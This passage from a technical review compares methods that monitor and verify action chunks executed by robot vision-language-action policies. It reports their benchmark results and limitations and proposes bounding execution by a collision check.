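SV-VLA, from *Open-Loop Planning, Closed-Loop Verification* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), monitors a chunk without predicting future images. A large VLA plans 64 actions. While the robot executes them, a small network takes the latest image and a summary of the original plan and predicts what the next action should be. If the prediction differs too much from the planned action, the robot discards the rest of the chunk and calls the large model again.

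On three LIBERO task groups, SV-VLA's monitor recovered much, but not all, of the success lost by executing long chunks. The robot succeeded in 79.5% of episodes when it executed all 64 actions in each chunk without a monitor, and in 90.9% with SV-VLA. With chunks of 8 actions, it succeeded in 96.0% but needed almost twice as much computing time as with SV-VLA.

The paper's "safety threshold" only limits the difference between two predicted actions. If both networks steer the arm towards a glass, the difference is small and the robot continues. The small network also performs poorly on its own. When Wang and colleagues let it control the arm after the initial plan on one task group, the success rate was 15.5%.

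Most actions seem to have run without a comparison, although the method is supposed to compare every action. An average episode had 13.3 comparisons and 6.7 calls to the large model, or about two comparisons per call. On the one task group with published figures, the robot executed about 37 actions between calls. Each comparison took 81 milliseconds on the graphics card used for testing, which is longer than a LIBERO control step.

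DREAM-Chunk can change the robot's actions without calling the large model. The policy generates several chunks at once, and a small world model predicts the state of the robot and its surroundings at each step of each chunk. At every step, a program finds the chunk whose predicted state is closest to the actual one and executes that chunk's action for that step. If a push moves the arm to the left, the robot can switch to a chunk for which the world model predicted an arm position further left.

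In one experiment, a Franka arm had to insert a can into a box while someone moved the box. DREAM-Chunk with five chunks succeeded in 65% of trials, compared with 10% for a single chunk. With more chunks, success fell to 30–40%, but in those tests the policy ran on a remote computer and responded more slowly. On the smaller SO-101 arm, DREAM-Chunk raised success on three tasks by 10 to 20 percentage points, with 20 trials per task and method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had expected the arm to switch between clearly different strategies, but it mostly made small corrections. The method can only choose among movements that the policy proposes.

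The selection rule picks the chunk that best predicted the present, regardless of where it leads. If the arm has drifted towards an obstacle, the best match may be a chunk that directed the arm towards that obstacle from the start.

Switching also complicates safety checks. Suppose ten chunks have each passed a collision check. The robot may follow the first chunk for three actions, the sixth for two and the second after that, and no check has covered this combination. As with temporal ensembling, a designer has to check the action the robot is about to execute, starting from the arm's real position.

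### When the policy is consistently wrong

All of A³'s signals come from the policy, so the method can't recognise a wrong prediction that stays stable. For example, a policy trained on an empty table may predict the same path through a vase every time. The sampled chunks agree, and regenerating an action gives the same result, so A³ would accept the prefix. Chen, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest adding a world model or another independently trained predictor.

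Tests of A³ with damaged images show that consistency can depend only weakly on what the policy can see. With half of the pixels covered, A³ still executed 8.9 of 10 actions on average, and success fell from 98% to 89%. With heavy blur, it executed 8.1 actions and succeeded in only 66% of trials. A³ did better than a fixed horizon in both cases. But a robot that can barely make out the scene should commit to far fewer actions, and the consistency signal reduced the number only slightly.

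Liu and colleagues divided undisturbed episodes into two groups by how uncertain the policy was when it committed to a chunk, as measured by the best policy-based signal. The policy was confident in 77% of the episodes, and these contained 74% of the failures, so its confidence was almost useless for predicting which episodes would fail. CheckVLA's risk score did much better, since the 34% of episodes with high risk contained 65% of the failures. A quarter of all failures still occurred when both the policy's uncertainty and the risk score were low.

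A separately trained world model helps because it need not share the policy's mistakes. But comparing its predictions with new images can fail to detect a bad action if the model correctly predicts the result, which Kim, Lee and colleagues illustrate with a missed grasp. Similarly, if the planned path pushes a vase off the table and the world model predicts this, the mismatch between the predicted and new images stays small.

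PAV comes closer to evaluating the result, because it estimates whether the task can still succeed. But it learns which actions are good from task outcomes. If the arm knocks over a bottle and then puts the bowl in the right place, the episode counts as a success, and training raises the score of the actions that hit the bottle. Relabelling such episodes as failures would probably make PAV avoid more collisions, but its scores would still be learned estimates without proof.

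### Using these signals together with a safety check

None of the five studies reports a collision rate in its main results, so none shows that its signal makes a robot safer. PAV, A³, CheckVLA and SV-VLA report task success and the amount of computation used. DREAM-Chunk also lists how its real-robot trials failed, such as missed grasps and stuck objects, but doesn't count collisions. Detecting a slipped object early could well prevent some accidents, but executing longer prefixes to save computing time could cause more. The success rates can't show which effect is larger.

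In the terms used for other checks, a prefix that A³ accepts has a verified length for self-consistency. Its verified length for collisions is still zero unless another check has covered it. An engineer can combine the two by letting the learned signal shorten execution but never extend it beyond what the collision check has covered:

$$n=\min(h_{\text{learned}},\,v).$$

If PAV proposes 30 actions and 12 have passed the collision check, the robot executes 12. If PAV proposes 5, the robot executes 5. As with CAST's critic, an error in the learned signal can't make the robot execute an unchecked action.

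The rule also has to override any minimum the learned method sets. PAV always executes at least its shortest candidate prefix, which is five actions in the LIBERO tests. If only three actions have passed the collision check, the robot has to stop or switch to its backup manoeuvre after the third. With a backup rule like RAIL's, v counts only actions after which the robot can still stop safely.

An alarm from a monitor like CheckVLA could also start that backup. The robot would then brake along a verified path instead of following the suspect chunk for another 0.3 seconds. False alarms would cause a short stop in about one in twenty successful episodes. Any new actions the policy computes after the alarm need their own check before the robot executes them.
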